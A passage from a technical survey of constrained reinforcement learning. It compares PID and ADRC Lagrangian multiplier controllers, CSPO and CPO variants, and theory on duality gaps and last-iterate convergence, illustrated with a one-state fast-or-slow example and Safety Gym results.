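I_k &= \max\{0,\ I_{k-1}+\Delta_k\}\\
\partial_k &= \max\{0,\ C_k - C_{k-1}\}\\
\lambda_k &= \max\{0,\ K_P\Delta_k + K_I I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\}
\end{aligned}
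$$

With $K_P = K_D = 0$ this is the usual multiplier update.

The proportional term $K_P\Delta_k$ depends only on the current violation, so it has no lag. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 35 and then to 25, with $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_P = 0.1$. The integral term goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and stays there. The proportional term falls from 2 to 1 to 0, so the whole penalty drops from 2.2 to 0.3 by the time the cost reaches the limit. In the fast-or-slow example, this term supplies the missing friction:

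$$\frac{d^2p}{dt^2} + \eta K_P\,\frac{dp}{dt} + \eta K_I\,(p-0.25) = 0.$$

The derivative term can act before any violation. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 under the same limit, $K_D = 0.1$ adds 1 to the multiplier. The proportional term subtracts 0.5 because the cost is still 5 below the limit, which leaves a multiplier of 0.5. The derivative term ignores falls in cost, so it does not slow a return to safety. In the fast-or-slow example, it makes the cost rise more slowly but adds no friction.

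The integral term is still necessary because the fast-or-slow machine needs a multiplier of 6 when its cost is exactly at the limit, where the other two terms are zero. With the proportional term alone, the multiplier can be 6 only if the cost stays $6/K_P$ above the limit.

The right gains depend on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times as large, the right multiplier is too, and a controller with the old gains takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient:

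$$(1-u)\,\nabla V_r - u\,\beta\,\nabla V_c, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\lVert\nabla V_r\rVert}{\lVert\nabla V_c\rVert}.$$

In the fast-or-slow example $\beta$ is 6, so reward and cost balance at $\lambda = 1$, and they still do if the rewards are ten times as large. The classical Lagrange multiplier is now $\lambda\beta$. In experiments on the easier Goal task with the Point robot, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, training differed greatly without the rescaling and was nearly identical with it.

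### Results in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues added the controller to PPO and tested it on four Safety Gym tasks with many values of $K_I$, both with and without a proportional term. They averaged four runs per setting and measured safety by adding up the excess over the limit across all updates.

For $K_I$ below 0.1, the proportional term lowered the total excess in all four tasks. On the harder Goal task with the four-legged Doggo and a limit of 50, gains of $K_P = 0.25$ and $K_P = 1$ reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise once $K_I$ exceeded 0.0001. Some of these settings combined high reward with a low total excess, which no value of $K_I$ achieved without the proportional term. Both versions were tested over the same range of $K_I$, so this is good evidence for the proportional term.

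A high $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but it reduced the reward. On the Button task with Doggo, $K_I = 0.1$ made the multiplier swing between its extremes, so the robot could seldom pursue reward. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe the extreme case in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. For a fixed policy, the multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is zero if the cost is below the limit and the highest value allowed if it is above. Their rule changes the problem so that the best multiplier varies gradually.

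On the same Button task, with a limit of 200, the derivative term removed the overshoot that the other two terms left. But the Doggo examples have limits between 50 and 200, so they do not show whether a steadier multiplier would have helped Doggo make progress under the benchmark's usual limit of 25. The policy network also had a memory, unlike those in the original benchmark.

### Damping in place of slow multipliers

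Borkar's proof does not cover PID control. It requires the multiplier to move ever more slowly relative to the policy, but a proportional term changes the multiplier as soon as the cost changes, and the controller's gains never shrink.

Friction partly replaces the old conditions. In the equation for the fast-or-slow machine, the policy and multiplier settle at the right values for any positive gains, even if both move at similar speeds. But this argument assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Stooke and colleagues leave to future work a rigorous analysis and a theory of how to choose the gains.

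With constant gains, the noise in the measured cost also never averages out. In the previous section's example with crowded layouts, the measured cost varied by about 14 from batch to batch, so with $K_P = 0.1$, chance alone moves the multiplier by about 1.4. Smoothing the measurements, as Stooke and colleagues did, reduces this noise but brings back some of the lag.

### Independent tests of PID control

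*Saute RL* (2022), which introduced a competing method, found no significant difference between PID control and the plain multiplier "even after significant tuning efforts". On a Car task, the average cost during training was lower with PID control (13.7, compared with 16.7 without it), but the worst 1% of costs began higher, at 83 rather than 64.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the plain update with a controller that had no derivative term. They trained PPO with the Point robot on four navigation tasks, with six runs per method and a limit of 25. The table shows how often the cost exceeded the limit after first reaching it:

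| Task | Plain update | PI control |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 44.7% | 17.3% |
| Goal | 47.3% | never reached the limit |
| Button | 24.4% | 26.6% |
| Push | 20.8% | 2.2% |

They conclude that PID control needs careful tuning and is not a plug-and-play replacement. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they tried only one pair of gains, $K_P = K_I = 0.0001$, against a step size of 0.035 for the plain update. By the formulas in the paper, a cost 25 above the limit raises the plain multiplier by 0.875 per update and the controller's integral term by 0.0025. The integral term would then take 400 updates, or 8 million steps, to reach 1. The controller may have failed on Goal only because it was too slow, and the few violations on Push may also be due more to the multiplier's speed than to the proportional term.

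In the same study, the plain learned multiplier ended with a higher reward on Button and Push than the best fixed multiplier. With the learned multiplier, the robot first pursued reward and only later came back within the limit. Some overshoot may therefore be useful if only the final policy matters, which is a reason not to judge a method by its swings alone.

Tuning becomes harder still with several limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, in a task where each policy update affected all the costs, PID control tracked the limits fairly steadily only in a narrow range of gains, around $K_I = 0.001$.

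### A controller with a moving target

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). This method treats everything that affects the cost, such as noise and policy changes, as one disturbance, estimates that disturbance from recent costs and corrects for it.

ADRC also replaces the fixed limit with a target $r(t)$ that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, the limit is 25 and the tightening speed is 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 time units, 32 after 30 and 26 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in the penalty but tolerates some violations early in training.

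With $e = C - r$ for the distance from the target, the multiplier is

$$\lambda = (k_1+\omega k_2)\,e + (k_2+\omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_1\!\int\! e\,dt - \ddot r,$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are gains, dots stand for rates of change and $\omega$ sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. Zhang and colleagues prove that PID control is a special case. The formula also shows how close the two methods are, because with a fixed target it is simply a PID rule with gains $k_1+\omega k_2$, $\omega k_1$ and $k_2+\omega$. The new parts are the moving target and a procedure that adjusts $\omega$ during training.

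They tested the controller with four learning algorithms, including DDPG and TD3, which reuse old data. The table gives the percentage of training with a cost above the limit, for the plain multiplier, PID control and ADRC in turn:

| Algorithm | Car, Push | Racecar, Goal |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.5, 62.4, 42.2 | 80.9, 72.3, 47.1 |
| TRPO | 54.9, 44.8, 29.1 | 64.3, 49.3, 34.0 |
| DDPG | 65.5, 52.4, 47.4 | 71.4, 72.1, 68.4 |
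| TD3 | 80.9, 70.5, 40.6 | 75.3, 73.3, 71.2 |

The abstract reports reductions of up to 74%. The reductions in this table range from 4% to 50% relative to the plain multiplier, and even the best result exceeds the limit during 29% of training.

With PPO on the Racecar task, removing the moving target from ADRC raised violations from 33% to 65% of training, still below the 79% under PID control. ADRC without the moving target is itself a PID rule, so the remaining difference must come from the gains or their adjustment, which suggests that the PID baseline had room for improvement. ADRC also needs tuning, since violations on the same task ranged from 20% to 70% as $k_1$ went from 0.01 to 1. The moving target seems to help a good deal, but the comparison does not show how much of ADRC's total advantage would remain against a well-tuned PID controller.

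### Corrections scaled to the slope of the cost

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) accounts for how strongly the cost responds to a change in the policy. Let $g$ be the amount by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and $\nabla g$ its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. If the cost were linear in those parameters, the shortest step back to the limit would have length $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$. When the cost is steep, a short step is enough, and a longer one would overshoot.

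Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) builds this into the penalty. While the policy breaks the limit, the effective multiplier is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,g}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is the share of the violation that the correction aims to remove, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Within the limit, the extra term disappears. It is therefore a proportional term that acts only during violations, with a gain that adapts to the slope.

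Belouadah and colleagues prove that this correction does not change which points satisfy the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. They also prove convergence to an approximate such point, given smooth functions, a strictly feasible policy and suitable step sizes. The number of steps grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$, so ten times the accuracy can take a million times as many steps. This result can replace the older proofs, but it guarantees only a local solution of an approximate problem, which may not be the best policy.

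The experiments compared CSPO with eleven baselines on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 25 and five runs per method. CSPO finished within the limit in all nine. The plain multiplier and PID control each exceeded it in four, usually by less than 2. CSPO also had consistently few violations during training, although this measure excludes the first 30%, when a slow multiplier is likely to overshoot most.

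The PID baseline again appears to have had poorly chosen gains. On Goal with the Car robot, it scored 6.2, against 27.7 for the plain multiplier. Since the plain update is PID control with two gains set to zero, a tuned controller should have come close to the plain result. CSPO, by contrast, used one value of $\alpha$ for the navigation tasks and another for the velocity tasks. Its advantage over the plain multiplier is more believable than its advantage over PID, but smaller. On Goal with the Point robot, CSPO scored 23.8 and the plain multiplier 21.8, with overlapping confidence intervals.

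Together, these studies support using the proportional term to reduce oscillations. They do not show that any of the newer rules would keep its reported lead if every baseline received the same tuning.

### Repairs to CPO

Projection-based constrained policy optimization (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues published in 2020, splits CPO's update into two steps. It first takes the best step for the reward inside the trust region, ignoring the cost. It then moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the fast-or-slow machine's initial policy goes fast with probability 0.5, the reward step raises this to about 0.57 and the projection then lowers it to 0.25. CPO would need several recovery steps to get there. The paper bounds how much reward an update can lose and how far its cost can exceed the limit. For a policy that starts within its limit, the bound on the excess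 has the same form as CPO's, so it is just as loose at the usual discount factors.

First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), the two-step method mentioned earlier, avoids CPO's matrix $H$ because its first step has an explicit solution:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_r(s,a)-\lambda A_c(s,a)}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ is the multiplier for the trust region. In the fast-or-slow example, this multiplies the odds of going fast by $\exp((6-\lambda)/\kappa)$. Ordinary gradient steps then move the network towards $\pi^*$. The paper gives an approximate bound on the worst violation during training. But the practical version keeps $\kappa$ fixed and learns $\lambda$ by adding up violations, so it brings back the integral control that CPO had avoided.

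Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), by Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), has no multiplier. It takes a step to raise the reward if the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and otherwise takes a step to lower the cost. Uchibe and Doya had tested a similar rule in 2009 and found that it seldom followed the reward's gradient. Xu, Liang and Lan prove that, with lookup tables and a suitable tolerance, the reward shortfall and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ updates. The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from those at which the algorithm took a reward step, not to the final policy.

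C-TRPO, which Milosevic and colleagues published in 2025, changes the measure of distance in the trust region. Belouadah and colleagues describe the addition as a barrier term that keeps unsafe policies out of the region. With a logarithmic barrier, for example, the distance is

$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) + \beta\Big(\frac{u}{u_k} - 1 - \log\frac{u}{u_k}\Big),$$

where $u_k$ and $u$ are the amounts by which the old and new policies stay below the limit. Here $\beta$ is the weight of the barrier. As $u$ approaches zero the distance becomes infinite, so with exact costs every update from a safe policy gives another safe policy. The price is slower progress near the limit. With $\beta = 1$ and a trust region of 0.01, the fast-or-slow machine moves from 0.10 to about 0.118 in its first update, where CPO reaches 0.145. In practice, the program has to estimate the new policy's cost from the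 old policy's data, so the error in the earlier example of the robot on the ledge can still occur.

The CSPO experiments include three of these four methods. Each cell shows the final reward, then the final cost, under a limit of 25:

| Method | Point, Goal | Humanoid, velocity |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 22.6, 26.9 | 6,213, 18.3 |
| PCPO | 19.8, 27.1 | 4,706, 14.7 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6, 30.8 | 5,296, 26.7 |
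| C-TRPO | 19.3, 24.8 | 5,451, 15.9 |
| Plain multiplier (PPO) | 21.8, 22.0 | 6,415, 25.5 |
| CSPO | 23.8, 23.7 | 6,497, 18.0 |

All three repairs obtained less reward than CPO in both tasks, and only C-TRPO had a cost below the limit on Goal. C-TRPO met the limit in all five velocity tasks but exceeded it in the other three navigation tasks. On Button with the Car robot, its cost was 34.8, compared with 33.3 for CPO.

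## Do the duality and convergence theorems hold for neural networks? 2019 to 2026

The theorems of Altman and Borkar cover lookup tables and the set of all randomised policies. Deep methods search only the policies that one network can represent, and they usually update the policy and the multiplier together, with step sizes that do not shrink to zero. Since 2019, several groups have worked out which of the classical guarantees still hold.

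### The duality gap of a network

A CMDP is not a convex problem if one describes a policy by its action probabilities. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and incurs a cost of 1 if it turns left at both, with a cost limit of 0.2. The policies "left, then right" and "right, then left" both have zero cost. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time at each junction, so its expected cost is 0.25, which exceeds the limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* that the reward may also fail to be concave. Nonconvex problems often have a duality gap.

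In 2019, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the duality gap over all policies is still zero, even with continuous states and actions, if rewards and costs are bounded and the Slater condition holds. The gap is zero because occupancy measures form a convex set, as in the classical theory.

They then allowed only policies $\pi_\theta$ from a parametrised function, such as a neural network. The parametrisation is $\epsilon$-universal if it comes close to every policy $\pi$ in every state, so that some $\theta$ satisfies

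$$\max_s \sum_a \big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big| \le \epsilon.$$

Let $P^*$ be the best constrained reward over all policies and $D_\theta$ the lowest Lagrangian upper bound for the network's policies. With discounted totals multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that they are amounts per step, the result is

$$P^* \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; P^* - \big(B_r + \lVert\lambda_\epsilon\rVert_1 B_c\big)\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

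Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ are the largest possible reward and cost of a step, and $\lambda_\epsilon$ contains the optimal multipliers of a stricter problem, in which each cost limit is lower by $B_c\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises for the same reason as in the CPO bound.

The paper gives the same formula for unscaled totals, but the error for those totals needs a second factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1 per step, and the network can't avoid leaving it with probability 0.001 per step for a state where the reward is 0 forever. Here $\epsilon$ is 0.002. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best total falls from 100 to about 91, but the unscaled formula allows a loss of only 0.2.

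Even the corrected bound is weak for typical discount factors. For the fast-or-slow machine, it allows a loss of $16\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ per step. With a discount factor of 0.99 and $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is 1.6, so the guaranteed reward is only 3.9, less than "always slow" earns. The true loss in this case is at most about 0.003, because the machine has only one state and errors can't build up. If $\epsilon$ is above 0.0025, the stricter cost limit is negative, so no policy can meet it and the bound guarantees nothing.

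For a network of fixed size, $\epsilon$ is a fixed number that nobody can measure, since it is a maximum over all states and policies. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that larger networks can make it smaller, but a larger network doesn't help if the form of the output is the obstacle. In the CPO experiments, for example, the policies are bell curves. An even mixture of two distant speeds is at a distance of about 1 from any one bell curve, however many layers compute the curve's centre. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, most parametrisations in the literature are not universal.

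Training adds a second source of error. Paternain and colleagues analyse dual descent, which learns a policy for the current multiplier, adjusts the multiplier according to the violation, and repeats. They assume that each learned policy brings the Lagrangian within some $\delta$ of its maximum. The upper bound then settles near $P^*$, with an error that includes $\delta$, the approximation error and a term proportional to the step size.

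Gradient steps do not guarantee a small $\delta$. The single-knob machine that got stuck at fast earlier stays there until the multiplier reaches 14. Fast is then worth −4 and slow is worth 4, so $\delta$ must be about 8, which is more than the difference in reward between fast and slow.

A small experiment shows both kinds of error. An agent had to cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path method found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap vanished. When a single gradient step replaced that method, the gap shrank more slowly. Making neighbouring squares share one set of action probabilities widened the gap, and with the largest groups of squares the agent could not learn to reach its goal.

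### Averages that no single policy achieves

A zero gap guarantees the right value, but not that training ends with the right policy. Suppose the fast-or-slow machine starts with a multiplier of 5.85, always takes the best action for the current multiplier, and then adds the cost minus 0.25 to the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Best action | Reward | Cost | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.85 | fast | 10 | 1 | 6.60 |
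| 6.60 | slow | 4 | 0 | 6.35 |
| 6.35 | slow | 4 | 0 | 6.10 |
| 6.10 | slow | 4 | 0 | 5.85 |

The cycle repeats every four updates. Over a cycle, the average reward is 5.5 and the average cost is 0.25, exactly the constrained optimum. But each policy in the cycle is either "always fast", which breaks the limit, or "always slow", which earns too little. Smaller steps don't help. With a step of 0.01, a multiplier that starts at 5.9985 stays within 0.006 of its correct value, but the policy still alternates between the same two policies.

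An operator could keep every policy from training and draw one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this requires storing all the policies, and that the limit then holds only on average over the draw, as it did for the operator who randomised once at the start.

With a lookup table, one can avoid the draw by averaging the occupancy measures and computing a single policy from the result, but this is impractical for a network. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that averaging policies is different from averaging their parameters. For example, a machine might almost always go fast when the parameter is 10 and almost always go slow when it is −10. If the parameter is 10 for a quarter of the cycle and −10 for the rest, its average is −5.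 With the usual logistic function, a parameter of −5 makes the machine go fast only 0.7% of the time instead of 25%.

### A global guarantee for the average

Most convergence results for policy gradients in CMDPs had been either asymptotic or limited to local optima. In 2020, Ding and colleagues introduced the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), which has a global guarantee after a finite number of updates. For a lookup table of action probabilities, its updates are

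$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s) &\;\propto\; \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{\eta_1}{1-\gamma}\big(A_r(s,a)-\lambda_k A_c(s,a)\big)\Big)\\
\lambda_{k+1} &= \min\big\{\Lambda,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\eta_2\,(V_c(\pi_k)-d)\}\big\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $A_r$ and $A_c$ are the advantages under the current policy. The cap $\Lambda$ comes from the classical bound on the multiplier, where $\xi$ is the slack of some strictly feasible policy.

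In each state, the first line is a standard rule from online learning, which multiplies the weight of an action by a factor that depends on how well it did. The performance-difference identity from the CPO section turns the gains in single states into a gain for the whole policy, so the lack of convexity does no harm. If rewards and costs are between 0 and 1, the journal version proves that after $T$ updates

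$$\frac1T\sum_{k}\big(V_r^*-V_r(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}, \qquad \Big[\frac1T\sum_{k}\big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big)\Big]_+\le\frac{2/\xi+4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}.$$

The bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions. For ordinary gradient steps on the action probabilities, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, with a factor that grows with the number of states and actions.

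The constants are large, though. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible total is 100, and the bound on the average shortfall falls to 1 only after 4.9 billion updates. The result also assumes exact advantages. When the program has to estimate them from runs, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ runs, so cutting the error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many.

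Both bounds apply to the average over all policies. Each update always improves the Lagrangian for the current multiplier, but it may worsen either the reward or the cost. Ding and colleagues show that training with a slightly lower limit eliminates the average violation. In the cycle above, however, a lower limit would only make "always fast" slightly less frequent.

### Regret with and without cancellation

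The difference between averages and single policies matters more if the policies run on a real system during training. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study a learner that doesn't know the transitions, rewards or costs and plays $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. They measure its violations in two ways:

$$\text{weak: } \sum_{k=1}^K \big(V_c(\pi_k)-d\big), \qquad \text{strong: } \sum_{k=1}^K \max\big\{0,\ V_c(\pi_k)-d\big\}.$$

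The weak sum lets episodes below the limit cancel episodes above it, while the strong sum counts only the violations. Both sums can also be computed for the shortfall in reward, which can be negative when a policy earns more by breaking the limit. If each policy in the machine's cycle runs for one episode of one step, both weak sums are zero after 1,000 episodes. The strong sums are 187.5 for cost and 1,125 for reward, and they grow in proportion to the number of episodes.

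Efroni and colleagues compare four optimistic algorithms. Each uses the data to compute a range of plausible values for the unknown quantities, then plans as if the most favourable values were true. If a rarely tried action might have a low cost, the learner tries it, and the range narrows. The optimal policy looks feasible under optimistic costs, so the planning problem always has a solution.

Two of the algorithms solve a linear program before every episode. Their strong sums grow in proportion to $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode tends to zero without cancellation between episodes. The other two use Lagrange multipliers and achieve the same growth rate only for their weak sums.

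Multiplier methods are attractive because they avoid solving large linear programs. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps, the two versions of the linear program have about 500,000 and 500 million unknowns. Efroni and colleagues left open whether a Lagrangian method could have a strong guarantee. They believed the difference was not an artefact of their proof, and the machine's cycle supports that belief, at least for the plain multiplier update.

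### Making the last policy converge

The first partial answer, in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, changes the Lagrangian. An augmented Lagrangian also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which breaks the tie between fast and slow. From a multiplier of 5.85 and with a step of 1, the machine now maximises

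$$4+6p-5.85\,(p-0.25)-\tfrac12\,(p-0.25)^2,$$

so it goes fast with probability 0.40. The multiplier rises by 0.15 to exactly 6, the best probability becomes 0.25, and both stay there. The price is a harder problem in each episode. The square of an expected total is not a sum of rewards over steps, so an ordinary MDP solver can't handle it. The method also requires a strictly feasible policy, and its proof doesn't cover function approximation.

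Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, wanted a guarantee for the last iterate when policy and multiplier move at the same constant speed. This drops both the shrinking steps and the separate timescales of Borkar's proof. Their regularised method adds two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\,\mathcal H(\pi) + \tfrac{\tau}{2}\lambda^2.$$

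The entropy $\mathcal H$ is highest when all actions are equally likely, so it rewards the policy for randomising. The last term shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update. Together, these terms give the problem a single solution, to which the updates converge, but it differs slightly from the correct one. With $\tau=0.01$, the machine settles at a probability of 0.31, which breaks the limit. With $\tau=0.001$, it settles at 0.256, but more slowly. A designer can correct the error by lowering the limit during training. At $\tau=0.01$, a limit of 0.19 gives a final probability of about 0.25.

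A second method in the same paper is "optimistic" in another sense. It uses the previous gradient to predict the next one, which damps the swings much as PID control does. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per update, but the factor depends on the problem and can be arbitrarily close to 1.

*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* combines regularisation with exploration and allows several limits. In its simulations, the strong sums of the unregularised multiplier methods can grow in proportion to the number of episodes, as in the machine's cycle, while those of the regularised methods do not. Each algorithm was run with the best of six settings, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference. The effect requires a real conflict between reward and limits, since otherwise there is little to make the methods oscillate.

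Lu and colleagues return to dual descent and add only the entropy term at first. The best policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping at 6. For the machine, the probability of going fast is

$$p(\lambda)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(6-\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=0.2$, a multiplier that starts at 5.85 and a step size of 1, the successive probabilities are 0.68, 0.20, 0.24 and 0.25. The multiplier settles at 6.22, and the final policy is the right mixture. In a larger problem, the entropy term also makes the policy randomise where it shouldn't. At $\tau=0.2$, an action worth 0.5 less than the only alternative still has a probability of about 8%.

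Solving the inner problem accurately for every multiplier is slow, so Lu and colleagues also analyse a version that makes one policy update per multiplier update. They add a leak to the multiplier and prove that the policy follows the moving optimum closely enough to converge.

The table compares these results for lookup tables, ignoring logarithmic factors. The rates for the last-iterate methods come from the comparison by Lu and colleagues, who count policy gradient evaluations, while Efroni and colleagues count episodes.

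| Result | What converges | Effort for an error of $\epsilon$ | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, NPG-PD | average over all policies | $1/\epsilon^2$ | exact gradients, Slater condition |
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programs | average without cancellation | $1/\epsilon^2$ | a feasible policy exists; a linear program per episode |
| Efroni and colleagues, multipliers | average with cancellation | $1/\epsilon^2$ | Slater condition |
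| Ding and colleagues, regularised | last policy | $1/\epsilon^6$ | one limit, Slater condition, coverage |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | last policy | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | as above; constants may be unbounded |
| *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* | last policy | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | finite horizon |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent | last policy | $1/\epsilon^2$ | accurate inner solution for each multiplier |
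| Lu and colleagues, one policy update | last policy | $1/\epsilon^5$ | no coverage needed |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy update, good start | last policy | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | accurate solution of the first inner problem |

"Coverage" means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. A robot that always starts at its charging station doesn't satisfy this.

Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the effort by ten billion at a rate of $1/\epsilon^{10}$, and by about 3,200 at $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. With $K$ policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent 3.5 becomes $2+3/2^K$, which is 2.75 for $K=2$. These are upper bounds, so a method with a poor bound may still do well in practice.

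### From tables to networks

Some of these proofs extend to log-linear policies, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top\phi(s,a)}$ for a fixed list of features $\phi$. The last layer of a network with discrete actions has this form, but training also changes the earlier layers, so the features do not stay fixed.

With fixed features, an approximation error remains that no amount of training removes. Ding and colleagues add this error to their $1/\sqrt T$ bounds for NPG-PD, and do the same for general smooth policies. The last-iterate results hold only under stricter limits on the error. Lu and colleagues keep the rate of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ only if it is at most of order $\epsilon^4$, which is about 0.0001 for a target error of 0.1, apart from constants. Earlier results required orders between $\epsilon^6$ and $\epsilon^{16}$, and $\epsilon^{16}$ is far smaller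 than any error a designer could check.

For more general policies, Lu and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Mondal and Aggarwal, which gives a rate of $1/\epsilon^4$ for problems with one constraint. The result assumes that every change in the parameters noticeably changes the action probabilities. Lu and colleagues note that even log-linear policies fail this condition. An ordinary deep network can easily fail it too, since changing the incoming weights of a hidden unit that is always off has no effect.

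Therefore, none of these theorems guarantees that the last policy of a typical deep training run is close to optimal or satisfies its constraints. They do explain why that policy can fail even in a one-state problem, and they support entropy terms and damping as remedies.

### Multipliers as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep the cycle and use it. Their example is a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third, $R_0$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or go back to $R_0$. Under the best policy, the robot chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step and spends a third of its time in each region.

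The robot cannot learn this policy from any fixed weighting of the three rewards. If time in $R_0$ has a weight of 1 and the other two weights are lower, the robot returns to $R_0$ whenever it can and spends half its time there. If another region has the highest weight, the robot stays in that region forever. If all three weights are equal, every policy earns the same reward, so maximizing the reward does not favor this one.

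Their remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. In training, the program samples multipliers along with states and learns a good policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ for each combination, using any standard algorithm with the reward $r-\lambda c$. In operation, the network stays fixed while the program raises or lowers the multipliers every few steps according to the costs so far, and the policy adjusts its actions to the new values.

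For the fast-or-slow machine, this means repeating the cycle forever, going fast on every fourth step. The multiplier acts as a memory because it equals its starting value plus the excess cost so far. In the cycle this excess never rises above 0.75, so the average cost over $T$ steps is at most $0.25 + 0.75/T$. The limit therefore holds in each long run, not only on average over runs.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run costs meet their limits with probability 1 and that the average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $\eta$ is the multiplier's step size and $B$ bounds the difference between a step's cost and its limit. They assume that a strictly feasible policy exists, that cost measurements are unbiased, and that the policy used is exactly optimal for each value of the multiplier.

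The last assumption is strong for a neural network. However, for fixed multipliers, at least one optimal policy never randomises, so a network that outputs a single bell curve can approximate it by centring the curve on the fast action when the multipliers are low and on the slow action when they are high.

A network that has learned the policies for all multipliers can also switch between them immediately. In the three-region problem, an ordinary primal-dual method had to relearn its policy each time a multiplier crossed its critical value. It took about 8,000 rollouts to respond, and its constraint violations were larger in the meantime.

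In a larger test, a simulated agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a plane. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. The task had no other reward, so the test doesn't show how much reward the method loses by meeting such requirements.

The guarantee also concerns very long runs. The procedure starts with multipliers of zero, so with a step size of 1 the fast-or-slow machine runs fast for the first eight steps. It never makes up for this excess, and its average cost is still about 0.31 after 100 steps and 0.256 after 1,000. With a step size of 0.01, which gives a tighter bound on the reward, it runs fast for the first 800 steps. A designer who knows the right multiplier can avoid most of this by starting near it.

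*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies a related idea to learning with average rewards. The extra state variable tracks the accumulated cost relative to the limit, and the learner's reward includes the change in a potential function of this variable. The potential is roughly quadratic near zero and linear further out, so a single step can change it only by a limited amount. An earlier method with a similar extra variable made the reward minus infinity as soon as a run exceeded its limit. The newer method enforces the limit less strictly, but makes it possible to prove bounds on both the regret and the violations.

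## From expected cost to the safety of single runs and states, 2006 to 2026

A robot in Safety Gym meets the usual cost limit if its cost averages 25 over episodes of 1,000 steps. It can do so by making 25 unsafe contacts in every episode, or by being unsafe at every step in 2.5% of episodes and never in the others. The two policies are equally safe by the definition of a CMDP.

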